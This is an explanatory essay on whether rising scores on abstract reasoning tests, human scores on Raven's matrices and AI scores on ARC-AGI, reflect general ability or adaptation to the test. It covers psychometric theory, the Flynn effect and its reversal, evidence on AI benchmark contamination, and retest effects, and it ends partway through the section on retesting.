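# Do rising scores on abstract reasoning tests show general ability or adaptation to the test?

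## What a higher score on an abstract reasoning test could mean

In an abstract reasoning test, people or AI systems must find a rule in a few examples and apply it to a new case, which takes little factual knowledge. Psychologists have given such tests to people since the 1930s. The best known is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a booklet of geometric patterns, each missing a piece. In 2019, the software engineer François Chollet released a counterpart for AI research, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI.

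Scores on both tests have risen steeply. Average scores on Raven's matrices rose from generation to generation during the twentieth century. AI systems made little progress on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzles, for almost five years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 the best systems solved more than 96 percent of them.

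A score on an abstract reasoning test can rise for several reasons. The test-takers may have become better at unfamiliar problems of every sort, or only at one sort of puzzle, through practice or training aimed at the test. The narrower gain comes from *test-specific adaptation*, which is any change that raises the score on one test or format without an equal rise in the ability the test is meant to measure. More computation per answer or a more favorable test set-up can also raise a score. A general improvement should show up on other unfamiliar problems, while a gain from adapting to matrices or grids should fade as soon as the problems look different. A single gain can easily have more than one of these causes, so the question is usually how much each contributed.

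### One matrix and one grid

An invented item like those in Raven's test has three rows of three figures, with the bottom right corner blank. The top row holds a circle, a square and a triangle, the middle row a square, a triangle and a circle, and the bottom row a triangle and a circle. The figures in the left column are white, those in the middle are striped, and those on the right are black. Each row contains each shape once, and the shading depends on the column, so the missing figure is a black square. The test taker picks it from six to eight options. A good item writer will include a white square and a black triangle among them, to catch people who spotted only one of the two rules.

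The standard form of the test has 60 such items, in five sets of twelve that get harder as they go. John C. Raven developed the test with Lionel Penrose and published it in 1938. He found the mental tests of the day cumbersome to give and hard to interpret, and he wanted a simple measure of what he called eductive ability, the ability to think clearly and make sense of complexity.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) illustrates ARC puzzles with one from ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids. Each input is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in every row. In the output, each row is a single colour, which depends on whether the grey cell was at the left, in the middle or at the right. The solver then gets a new input and has to produce the whole output grid. The examples do not fully determine the rule. The paper mentions a program that generates more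 instances of this puzzle using a broader rule, in which wider rows are split into three regions. That rule fits every example, though a solver would have little reason to think of it.

ARC puzzles typically come with three to five example pairs, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has two attempts and must match the answer exactly, so a lucky guess is much less likely than on a multiple-choice test. Chollet limited the knowledge the puzzles require to objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry, which developmental psychologists regard as part of what all people start with. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps this format with harder rules, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with interactive games.

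Chollet had a particular theory of what the puzzles should measure. In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", from which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark's contests, takes its own definition, he described a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition has three qualifications:

- *Priors* are what the system has built in before it starts.
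- *Experience* is the practice or data it has had since.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the distance between what it has practised and what it now has to do.

Suppose two systems both solve 80 percent of a set of puzzles, one after seeing three examples of each and the other after training on hundreds of thousands of similar puzzles. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent because it needed less data. ARC Prize concludes that developers with unlimited training data can increase a system's skill in a way that hides how well it generalises.

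In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. A narrower but more pressing problem for interpreting scores is that the percentage of puzzles solved is itself a measure of skill. It can be used to judge efficiency only alongside an account of the priors and experience that went into it, and for most commercial AI models nobody outside the company has that account.

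### Fluid intelligence and g

Raven's test and Chollet's are both meant to measure *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rather than use stored knowledge. The term comes from the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who by 1941 had distinguished it from crystallised intelligence, the kind that shows in vocabulary or general information.

Cattell was reworking an idea from Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. In his data, French marks correlated .67 with English marks and .65 with the ability to tell musical pitches apart. Spearman attributed this pattern to a general factor, *g*, which summarises the positive correlations among different mental tests. A test's correlation with this factor is called its *g loading*. Raven's matrices have one of the highest,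 around .80. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in people's scores that is associated with *g*, about 64 percent. The remaining 36 percent or so reflects chance and skills specific to matrices.

Psychologists have long disagreed about what lies behind g. Godfrey Thomson showed early on that the same correlations between tests could arise without a single general ability, if each test drew on a different sample of many small ones. Correlations also describe only how people differ from one another at a given time. If a leaked trick raised every taker's score by ten points, the correlations and the test's g loading would stay the same. A high g loading is therefore a reason to trust a test for ranking people, but it cannot show that a rise in the average score is a rise in g.

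### Construct validity

Fluid intelligence can only be measured through tests, so there is no independent measure to check a reasoning test against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses this problem. An employer who uses a block-moving test to predict job performance needs only a correlation between scores and performance, but a psychologist who interprets the score as a measure of a *construct*, an attribute that nobody can observe directly, needs much more evidence. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended ability.

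The evidence comes from a web of expected relations that Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. Researchers use theory to predict how the construct should relate to other constructs and to behaviour, then test those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl's example is an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. It correlates .68 with an established anxiety scale and .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is. These correlations between measures expected to be related are *convergent evidence*. The test has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes it hard to argue that it really measures academic ambition. This is *discriminant evidence*, which counts against rival interpretations of the score. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the comparison measure or the theory, and researchers cannot tell which from the failure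 alone.

Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. So a score of 90 percent on the ARC puzzles may be good evidence that a system can do grid puzzles but poor evidence that it can reason about anything new. Messick distinguished two ways an interpretation can go wrong. The test can be too narrow and miss parts of the construct, or the scores can contain *construct-irrelevant variance*, meaning that they differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Some of these reasons make the test too hard for certain takers, as when slow readers lose marks on a history exam. Others make it too easy. Messick's examples are a reading test with a passage that some pupils already know and a sight-reading test with a piece that some musicians have practiced.

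Messick admitted that people can disagree about what counts as irrelevant. For example, an ARC solver has an advantage if it has learned to break any grid into objects before looking for a rule. This could count as a trick of the format or as part of reasoning about scenes, depending on how one defines the ability being tested.

Cronbach and Meehl also gave a criterion for judging a test when coaching raises scores, which they took from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching also improves a pupil's intellectual work in school, the test may be a sound measure of intellectual functioning. The test has poor validity for that purpose if the score rises without any improvement in schoolwork. The same reasoning applies to a language model trained on artificial puzzles.

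### The parts of a score

Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, has a simple model that makes this reasoning exact. It splits a taker's score on any test, call it test j, into parts:

score on test j = intercept + loading × ability + test-specific skill + error

*Ability* is the general ability that several tests share, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how far takers spread around the average. The *loading* is the number of points the score rises for each standard deviation of ability, unlike the .80 for Raven's test, which was a correlation. *Test-specific skill* is whatever helps only on test j, such as a habit of checking the shading in the columns. *Error* covers luck and lapses. The *intercept* is the score of a taker whose ability and specific skill are both at zero, the starting average. It depends on test conditions, such as how clear the instructions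 are or how long takers have.

Now compare the average score of a group at two times. Over many takers the errors cancel out. If the loading has stayed the same, subtracting the earlier average from the later one leaves

change in mean score = change in intercept + loading × change in mean ability + change in mean specific skill

A six-point rise on a test with a loading of 10 could mean that ability went up by 0.6 standard deviations. It could also mean that test takers became more skilled at this one kind of item, that the new edition has better instructions, or some combination of the three. Measuring the mean more precisely cannot show how much each contributed, because the equation has one known quantity and three unknowns.

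Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, use a model with one term fewer, combining specific skill and error in a remainder that averages zero. When a whole group improves in a specific skill, the improvement therefore appears as a shifted intercept. They add that how to interpret such a shift depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who only wants to measure how well people do matrices can count it as a real gain, but someone who wants to measure fluid intelligence has to treat it as bias.

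Under the same model, a test is fair between groups if it has *measurement invariance*, meaning that takers of equal ability have the same expected score whichever group or period they belong to. Formally, E(Y | η, group) = E(Y | η), where Y is the score and η is the ability. Average scores may still differ between groups, but only because the groups differ in ability. In the model, this requires equal loadings and equal intercepts. The strict version, which covers the whole distribution of scores and not only the average, also requires the remainder to have equal spread. Unequal intercepts favour one group by the same number of points at every level of ability, while unequal loadings make the advantage grow or shrink with ability.

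Researchers can test for invariance when they have several tests of the same ability, because a change in ability alone should change each test's mean in proportion to its loading. For example, three tests might have loadings of 10, 8 and 5 points per standard deviation of ability. If mean ability rises by half a standard deviation and nothing else changes, the means should rise by 5, 4 and 2.5 points. Gains of 5, 4 and 12 points would suggest that something else also raised scores on the third test.

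Researchers often skip this step. Wicherts and Dolan cite a count of 110 invariance studies from 2005, of which only 27 had compared intercepts across groups. They also re-examined the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children. An earlier team had found equal loadings for immigrant and majority children and concluded that the test had only a little bias. When Wicherts and Dolan included the intercepts, they found severe bias.

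The statistical model is harder to apply to AI systems. Statisticians estimate loadings from how scores vary together across many test takers, and a new AI system is only one test taker. A loading found among people may not hold for AI systems, which may solve the same items by other means. The equation still lists the possible sources of a gain, even where nobody can estimate its terms.

### A worked example

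Suppose two reasoning tests, A and B, each have a loading of 10 points. A group trains on items like those in test A and sees nothing like those in test B. Afterwards, the group's mean score has risen by 30 points on A and 4 points on B.

Test B rose by 4 points. If ability alone caused that gain, ability rose by 4 / 10 = 0.4 standard deviations. This accounts for 4 of the 30 points gained on test A and leaves 26 for specific skill and the intercept. Somebody who looked only at test A and attributed the whole gain to ability would conclude that ability rose by 30 / 10 = 3 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person to a level that about one person in 740 reaches. But such a rise should have added 30 points to test B as well.

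The weak spot is the clause "if ability alone moved B". Other things may have pushed B up or down, and the answer changes with them:

| Points that B gained or lost for other reasons | Rise in ability (standard deviations) | Part of A's gain due to ability | Remainder on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 26 |
| +4 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| −6 | 1.0 | 10 | 20 |
| −26 | 3.0 | 30 | 0 |

In the second row, the group gained no ability and did better on B only because it had taken B once before, which is called a *practice effect*. An untrained comparison group that also takes B twice would reveal this. The third row could describe people who were tired by the time they got to B. Anyone who thinks A's whole gain was ability has to accept the last row, in which unrelated factors lowered scores on B by 26 points.

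The inference also needs other assumptions. Both tests must draw on the same ability, since B cannot register an improvement in something it does not measure. The loadings must be correct and stay constant. If B's loading were really 5, its gain of 4 points would mean a rise of 0.8 standard deviations. B must also be hard enough, because takers who already had nearly everything right could hardly have gained more. Finally, the 4-point gain is an estimate, and with a standard error of 2 points, the 95 percent interval for the rise in ability runs from about zero to 0.8 standard deviations.

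For AI systems, the doubtful assumption is usually that the model had no training on B. Beger and colleagues name OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 among the models reported to have trained on ARC-AGI-1's published puzzles, and they think other leading models probably had similar exposure. Few developers say what else was in their training data, so a second test that looks new to the researcher may resemble material the model was trained on.

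### Checks that narrow the possibilities

*Fresh items* guard against memory. A test-taker who has seen an item before may recall the answer, so if recall raised the score, new items of the same kind and difficulty should lower it. The ARC tests have a public set of items that anyone can download, a semi-private set and a private set. The testers use the semi-private set only with models they run through outside services, so its items pass through other companies' computers. The private set stays wholly offline. Test-takers who know the ARC format keep any advantage this gives them, even on new items.

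A *changed format* tests for that advantage. Beger and colleagues kept the rules of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and asked five models to use each rule in five other ways: write it as a program, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair that does, repair a faulty pair, and work back from an output to a possible input. Each model passed all five tasks on a share of puzzles 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its share of correct output grids. Part of this drop comes from requiring success on all five tasks. A model that passes each of five independent tasks 85 percent of the time will pass all five only 44 percent of the time, so the researchers report this kind of baseline next to their results.

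They also wrote 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed all five tasks in only 1 to 8 percent of cases. They estimate that the new puzzles are harder than those of ARC-AGI-1, so novelty alone cannot explain the low pass rates.

*Transfer* means improvement on tasks other than those the taker practised or trained on. Test B in the worked example and Gulliksen's look at the coached pupil's schoolwork were both checks for transfer. A gain on a second task is stronger evidence that the ability itself improved the more the task differs on the surface from the first, provided it requires the same ability. A failure to find transfer is weaker evidence against such improvement if the second task also requires knowledge that the taker lacks.

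Fair comparisons also need equal resources. From 1942, entrants to the British armed forces took a 20-minute version of Raven's test, and comparing their scores fairly with those of people who had unlimited time requires allowing for the time limit. For AI, the equivalent of time is *test-time compute*, the computation a system uses while it answers, for example on long reasoning or many attempts at the same puzzle. Some systems also use *test-time training*, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in response to a puzzle's examples before the model answers it.

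Vahdati and colleagues find that the cost per ARC puzzle varies between systems by a factor of about 100,000. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in a contest that limited hardware scored 24 percent, while a commercial model costing $13.62 per puzzle scored 84.6 percent. Better reasoning may well explain some of that gap, but it is impossible to tell how much from these two scores.

Finally, researchers can *inspect the method* a taker uses. Cronbach and Meehl thought that watching people work was one of the best informal ways to find out what a test measures, and they cited a navy aptitude test that turned out to involve two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Messick suggested having takers think aloud. With an AI system, researchers can read the reasoning it writes, ask it to state the rule, and examine its *harness*, the software around the model that gives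 it inputs, memory and tools during a test. A right answer alone doesn't show which method the taker used. In the invented matrix item above, the black square shares its colour with one tempting wrong option and its shape with the other, so a taker who picks the option with the most in common with the rest will be right without having looked at the matrix.

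## The rise in human scores on Raven's matrices over the twentieth century

An IQ score compares a person with others of the same period. For each new edition of a test, publishers set the average of a large sample at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so the average stays at 100 even if people get better at the test. Researchers can detect a rise only by giving the same people an old and a new edition, or by giving one unchanged test to successive generations. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, used the first method on American data in 1984. In *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987), he relied mainly on the second and found gains of 5 to 25 points within a single generation, with some of the largest on Raven's matrices and similar tests. Psychologists now call the rise the *Flynn effect*.

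### The Dutch conscripts

Some of Flynn's best data came from the Netherlands, where the army tested almost every 18-year-old man. For three decades it used the same 40 items from Raven's test, so Flynn could compare the share of men who got more than 24 of them right.

| Year of testing | Share with more than 24 of 40 right | Average IQ on the 1952 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | 31.2% | 100 |
| 1962 | 46.4% | 106 |
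| 1972 | 63.2% | 112 |
| 1981–82 | 82.2% | 121 |

The figures in the last column are calculated by assuming that scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread. In 1952, 31.2 percent of the men passed the mark of 24, so the mark was 0.49 standard deviations above that year's average. By 1981–82 it was 0.92 standard deviations below the average. The average had therefore risen by 1.41 standard deviations, or about 21 IQ points.

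The items had not changed, and nearly all young men took the test, so a change in who took it cannot explain much of the gain. The men were also old enough that the gain cannot simply reflect children maturing earlier.

Flynn doubted that Dutch intelligence had risen by 21 points, and concluded that IQ tests measure a kind of abstract problem-solving that has only a weak causal link to intelligence. If the whole bell curve had shifted that far, the share of men with IQs above 150 would have risen from about one in 2,300 to about one in 38. He argued that the country should then have had "a cultural renaissance too great to be overlooked", and he saw no sign of one. Projecting the trend backwards gives equally odd results. The psychologist Ulric Neisser estimated that Americans of 1932 would have an average IQ of 80 by 1997 standards, and that nearly a quarter would count as intellectually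 deficient.

The absence of a cultural renaissance is evidence against a rise in intelligence only if the highest scores rose as much as the average. Researchers compared two large samples of Spanish children tested 30 years apart and found that the average had risen by 9.7 points but the top half had hardly gained. If the gains were mostly among low scorers, there is no particular reason to expect more geniuses.

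### Uneven gains

The rise was widespread, but its speed varied by period and type of ability. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) pooled 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost four million people tested between 1909 and 2013. Fluid scores rose by 4.1 points per decade, spatial scores by 3.0 and crystallised scores by 2.1. Fluid gains were fastest between 1924 and 1935, at 9.3 points per decade. They slowed to 2.0 around the Second World War, were 4.3 per decade from then until 1985, and fell to 2.2 afterwards. Crystallised scores almost stopped rising after 1987.

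Gains also differ between subtests of the same IQ test. Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, point out that children gained least on arithmetic, vocabulary and general information, the subtests closest to schoolwork, and far more on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common. An average child of the early 2000s would have scored at the 94th percentile of their grandparents' generation on Similarities.

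Schooling expanded greatly during the century, and Raven's matrices were supposed to be the test that schooling and culture affected least. Most people would therefore have guessed that scores on Raven's would rise less than scores on other tests.

### Is the gain in g?

If general ability alone had risen, each subtest should have gained in proportion to its loading, as in the worked example of the previous section. Researchers have checked this in several ways, of which tests of measurement invariance are the most rigorous. In 2004, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied them to five test batteries, each of which two cohorts had taken years apart:

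- Dutch adults, tested in the late 1960s and the late 1990s
- Danish conscripts, tested in 1988 and 1998
- Dutch secondary school pupils, tested in 1984 and the mid-1990s
- Dutch children who took the RAKIT, tested in the early 1980s and the early 1990s
- Estonian schoolchildren, tested in the mid-1930s and the late 1990s

One study compared pairs of cohorts using a model in which a few common abilities explain how the subtest scores vary together. It tested whether the model still fitted the data when both cohorts had to have the same loadings, and then the same intercepts as well. The model failed mainly when the intercepts had to be equal, so some subtests favoured one cohort over another of equal ability.

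The gains therefore cannot come only from a rise in the abilities that the subtests share, though those abilities may also have risen. The method compares the subtests of a battery, so it cannot separate the gain on a single test such as Raven's into shared and test-specific parts.

An older and simpler check, the *method of correlated vectors*, correlates the g loadings of the subtests with their score gains. A strong positive correlation is supposed to mean that the gain is in g. Te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013), in *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, combined 11 such comparisons, with 16,663 test takers in total, and found a correlation of −.38, meaning that gains tended to be smaller on subtests with higher g loadings.

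That result cannot support the conclusion that g did not rise, because a correlation shows only whether two lists rise and fall together, while the size of a gain in g depends on the amounts. The three tests from the previous section have loadings of 10, 8 and 5 points and gains of 5, 4 and 12. The two lists correlate at −.87, but the same gains would appear if ability had risen by half a standard deviation and test takers had also learned something useful for the third test. The method can also err in the other direction. Gains of 15, 14 and 12.5 points would correlate perfectly with the same loadings, even if 10 points of each came from clearer instructions. Conor Dolan, one of Wicherts's co-authors, had criticised the method in 2000 for failing to distinguish between competing models, and recommended tests of invariance instead.

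Pietschnig and Voracek also concluded that the gains were not in g, because scores rose more on tests with low g loadings. But they assumed that crystallised tests had the highest loadings and fluid tests the lowest, instead of estimating the loadings from their samples. Their result therefore largely repeats the finding that fluid scores rose faster. The assumption also fits poorly with the g loading of around .80 usually given for Raven's matrices, a fluid test.

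The most recent attempt avoids some of these problems. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analysed the scores of 1,187 twins from the area of Louisville, Kentucky, who took one or more of three editions of the Wechsler test for children between 1957 and 1999. In simplified form, their model is

score on a subtest = loading × g + direct effect of birth year + direct effect of test edition + error

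Birth year and edition can also affect g itself. If the entire gain came through g, they would have no direct effect on any subtest, but they did affect some directly. Nonverbal subtests gained more than their loadings implied, and verbal subtests gained less. However, nonverbal scores gained more when the researchers compared test editions, while verbal scores gained slightly more when they compared children by birth year. None of the 11 subtests was a matrix test.

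### Health, schooling and feedback

Genetic change is too slow to explain gains of this size, so nearly all the serious explanations are environmental. Better nutrition is one of the oldest. It fits the evidence that people grew taller over the same period and that malnutrition lowers fluid scores more than crystallised ones. Better nutrition would also explain why the weakest scorers gained most in countries such as Spain, since they were probably the worst fed.

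The Dutch data allow a rough test of whether better nutrition explains the rise. Conscripts examined in 1962 had been newborn or in the womb during the famine of 1944–45, yet their scores fit the trend, "as if the famine had never occurred", as Flynn wrote. Some months of hunger may be weak evidence about the effects of decades of improving diet. But better nutrition in early life should also help children as much as adults, and Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains in fluid intelligence among adults. The same objection applies to the decline of infectious disease, which would have left growing brains with more energy. Nutrition and disease may both have contributed, especially in poorer countries and in the early decades, without accounting for the whole rise.

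The causal evidence for schooling is stronger. A 2018 review led by the psychologist Stuart Ritchie covered some 600,000 people, including pupils kept in school longer by changes in the law. It estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Longer schooling would also help explain the larger gains among adults.

The rise is hard to attribute to schooling alone, because children too young for school also gained, and gains remain when researchers compare people with equal schooling. The weak rise in vocabulary and arithmetic scores is another problem for the schooling explanation if schools raised Raven's scores by teaching those subjects. It is less of a problem if pupils also learned to sort things into categories and follow rules that have no practical point.

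Flynn came to favour an explanation of that kind, arguing that modern people see the world through "scientific spectacles". A person today who is asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common says that both are mammals, whereas someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The older answer is true and perhaps more useful, but it earns no credit on the Similarities subtest. Schools, office work and technology gave people practice in classifying things and reasoning about hypothetical cases. The explanation fits the pattern of subtest gains well, partly because Flynn developed it with that pattern in mind. It does not yet specify which Raven's items should have become easier.

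Studies of twins attribute much of the variation in adult IQ to genes, which seems to make the environment's influence too small to raise the average by 20 points. In 2001, Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed a feedback model to explain how it could. In their model, people who are slightly better at something seek out company and work that make them better still, so small initial differences grow. Each person's environment also includes other people's abilities, so an improvement can spread through a whole society.

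If, for illustration, each point gained leads, through a better environment, to a further 0.8 points, the total effect of one initial point is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 points. Pietschnig and Voracek note that nobody has tested the model directly, though most of their findings are consistent with it. The model explains how a modest cause could have a large effect, and is compatible with almost any view of which skill improved.

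### Guessing and familiarity with tests

Scores may have risen partly because people became better at taking tests. Raven's matrices are multiple-choice, so someone who guesses at the hard items will on average outscore an equally able person who leaves them blank. The psychologist Christopher Brand suggested that later generations were less cautious and guessed more. Studies in Estonia and the German-speaking countries have since found that guessing contributed to rising scores, but that substantial gains remained after allowing for it.

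Blind guessing could not have produced the Dutch gain. With six to eight options per item, a man who guesses at ten items he would otherwise have skipped gains between one and two marks on average. Ruling out some options first improves his odds, but that requires part of the reasoning. Scores also rose on knowledge tests where guessing helps little, and they rose before group multiple-choice tests were common.

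Familiarity with tests is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Children who take the same IQ test twice usually gain five or six points. That is too little to explain a rise of 21, but people may learn more from a lifetime of puzzles, forms and exams than from one earlier test. Armstrong and Woodley (2013) argued that the Flynn effect works in the same way as these retest gains. They rated 14 tests on how far people can solve the items by working out a few rules and reusing them. The more a test depended on such rules, the more its scores had risen, with a correlation of about .60. With only 14 tests, the 95 percent interval runs from about .1 to .86, and this is again a correlation between two short lists. Still, learned rules should help most on tests like Raven's matrices, which use the same few kinds of rule throughout.

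### Fox and Mitchum's item analysis

Mark Fox and Ainsley Mitchum turned these general ideas into predictions about individual Raven's items. They started from the observation that some analogies can be solved by matching things that look alike, while others cannot. In a letter version of one of their examples, KMB is to BKM as TKT is to MM and a blank. The missing letter is K, because each side of the analogy consists of three pairs of letters and only K lacks a partner. Nothing about the letter K suggests that it should be treated as half of a pair, so the solver has to set aside their first description of the letters and try out roles until one fits.

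They sorted the rules in Raven's items into three levels, according to how different the corresponding objects are:

- At level 1, the objects look alike and sit in the same place. In the invented item at the start of this report, every figure in the left column is white.
- At level 2, they share either their look or their place. In the same item, each row contains a circle, but its position changes.
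- At level 3, they share neither. A rule such as "two of a kind" may apply to lines in one row and to curves in the next, in different positions.

One hypothesis is that later generations had become better at matching dissimilar objects. If so, the gains should be largest on items with high-level rules. Having many rules can also make an item hard, but under this hypothesis the number of rules should not affect the gain.

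To test this, they needed old results for each item. They found pass rates for the 36 items of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, the harder version of the test, from 2,256 young people in Britain around 1961. Most were air force recruits, and the rest were trainee teachers and applicants for telephone engineering jobs. For the later generation, they combined five studies, covering 1,611 students born around 1990. The two groups had almost the same average pass rate, 60 percent in the earlier group and 63 percent in the later one, so any difference between them would lie in which items they got right.

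They then subtracted each item's earlier pass rate from its later one and correlated the difference with the item's two features. Because items with more rules also tend to have more dissimilar objects, they held one feature constant while examining the other. The change in pass rate had a correlation of .60 with dissimilarity (95 percent interval .34 to .78) and −.10 with the number of rules (−.41 to .24). As predicted, the later students did relatively better where the objects were dissimilar. Each of the five later studies showed the same pattern when compared separately with the 1961 group, with correlations between .33 and .55.

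Pass rates have the most room to differ on items of middling difficulty, so any feature typical of those items could seem to predict the gain. Fox and Mitchum checked for this artefact and found no sign of it. Other weaknesses are harder to remove. The earlier group was British and mostly male, while the later one came from four other countries and was mostly female. The 1961 group also scored unusually well for its time. Matching the groups on total score made the comparison between items cleaner, but it meant the study examined a change in the pattern of correct answers rather than the 20-point gain itself.

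In a second study, Fox and Mitchum looked at wrong answers. A wrong option often satisfies some of an item's rules, so the option a person chooses shows how far they got. The study compared 151 students with 72 people aged about 73, who belonged to the same generation as the 1961 group. The students got more items right, averaging 17.1 out of 32 against 10.8. But among people with the same total, the older ones had picked options that satisfied more rules. The same score therefore reflected different reasoning in the two groups, which is a failure of measurement invariance within Raven's test itself. Fox and Mitchum interpret this to mean that the older people could keep track of rules as well as students with the same score, but lost points because they failed to find the more abstract ones.

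The evidence for that last step is incomplete. The answers did not separately support the prediction about dissimilar objects, perhaps because too few of the wrong options could test it. The two groups also differed in age by more than fifty years. The same psychologists later found comparable violations in series-completion tests between cohorts of the same age, which makes ageing a less likely explanation.

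If this account is right, people acquired an approach that helps whenever a problem has an unfamiliar structure, and helps most when that structure repeats from item to item. The gain would then be more than a test-taking trick but less than a rise in general ability. This would explain why scores rose a lot on Similarities and Raven's but only a little on vocabulary, where there is no hidden structure to find.

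### The reversal

Since the 1990s, average scores have stalled or fallen in several countries. In *The negative Flynn Effect*, Dutton, van der Linden and Lynn (2016) found nine studies reporting declines in seven countries. Some researchers blamed genetic change, on the theory that people with lower scores were having more children. Others blamed immigration.

Norway has the data to test such claims, because its army has tested most young men and official registers record who their brothers are. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, studied men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose until the cohorts of the mid-1970s and then declined. The rise, the turning point and the decline all appeared when they compared brothers with the same mother and father. If the decline had come from a change in which families were having children,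 the population average would have fallen, but brothers born in different years would have scored the same on average. Genetic change between generations cannot be the reason either, because these brothers inherited their genes from the same two parents.

This is strong evidence that the causes are environmental, but it does not identify them, as Bratsberg and Rogeberg say. It also does not show whether reasoning got worse, because scores could have fallen as the test became outdated. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of conscript testing, describes sharp Norwegian declines in arithmetic and vocabulary, which some researchers attribute to calculators and to outdated words in the test. It also cites recent work that attributes the changes in the Norwegian Armed Forces' scores to shifts in the test's properties and to people specialising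 in different abilities.

American results are mixed. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (2024) puts the recent gain on the main adult IQ test at 1.2 points per decade, less than half the usual rate. Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues studied nearly 400,000 American adults who took a free online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on matrix reasoning and on letter and number series, but rose on a task of rotating three-dimensional shapes. Participants chose to take the online test, and the mix of people who did so may have changed over the years.

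Scores on Raven's matrices have recently risen again in German-speaking countries. Researchers gave the standard version of the test to representative samples totalling 1,223 people in 2001, 2011, 2018 and 2024, and checked that the scores were comparable. Scores stagnated over the first decade and then rose, in one interval at a rate of 11 points per decade. Such rapid shifts are hard to reconcile with a slow change in some basic mental capacity.

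*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores on several tests rose in Austria between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between the tests weakened. Giangrande and colleagues point out that the strength of such correlations depends on several features of the tests and the population, and does not indicate whether average g is higher or lower, although the paper's title suggests that g itself fell.

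### Few facts, but not free of culture

The Dutch gain is enough to refute the view that Raven's matrices are nearly free of culture. Psychologists held that view because the items require so little knowledge, but a test can leave out facts and still depend on habits of thought that some societies teach more than others. Within thirty years, with the items unchanged, something in the environment raised the Dutch average by more than a standard deviation. Differences between countries are consistent with this. Fox and Mitchum cite a review of Raven's results from nearly a quarter of a million people, in which scores were higher where the people tested, and their country as a whole, had more education.

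Even the test's g loading may depend on the period. A skill cannot make people's scores differ if everybody or nobody has it. Fox and Mitchum therefore expect a test that relies on a learned approach to correlate best with other tests when about half the population has learned it. They see support in the low g loadings of Raven's matrices in sub-Saharan Africa, where fewer people may have acquired the approach. The figure of .80 would then apply to particular populations at a particular time.

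Psychologists still disagree about whether to call the change a rise in intelligence. By 2012, Flynn had moved away from his 1987 verdict. A learned habit of looking for abstract relations can count as part of fluid intelligence if the term means success with unfamiliar problems, but it is an aid to taking tests if the term means a capacity that exists before such learning.

Gulliksen's criterion for coaching, whether people also do better intellectual work outside the test, would be the natural way to judge how much the gain matters, but there is little evidence on this. Robert Howard, a psychologist, pointed out that top chess players had become younger and that scientific articles and patents had increased. But chess players now have computers and better training, and there are far more scientists, so both trends could have occurred without any change in how well people reason.

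## Practice, coaching and training on human reasoning tests

Experiments can isolate the cause of a gain better than comparisons between generations, because schooling, health and familiarity with tests all changed together from one generation to the next. Psychologists have tried giving people the same test again, teaching them how its items work, and training them on a different task in the hope of improving their reasoning. Each method has raised scores on reasoning tests in at least some studies, but people seem to learn different things from them.

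### Taking the test again

In some hiring and admissions settings, up to half of applicants take an ability test more than once. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies of practice effects, with 134,436 people in 107 samples. The average gain was 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. A gain of that size would move an average scorer above about 60 percent of first-time takers.

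*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies covering 153,185 people, some of whom took a test four times. Scores rose until the third test and then levelled off. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) lists four meta-analyses of retesting, including that one, and gives the gain from the first test to the second as 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations.

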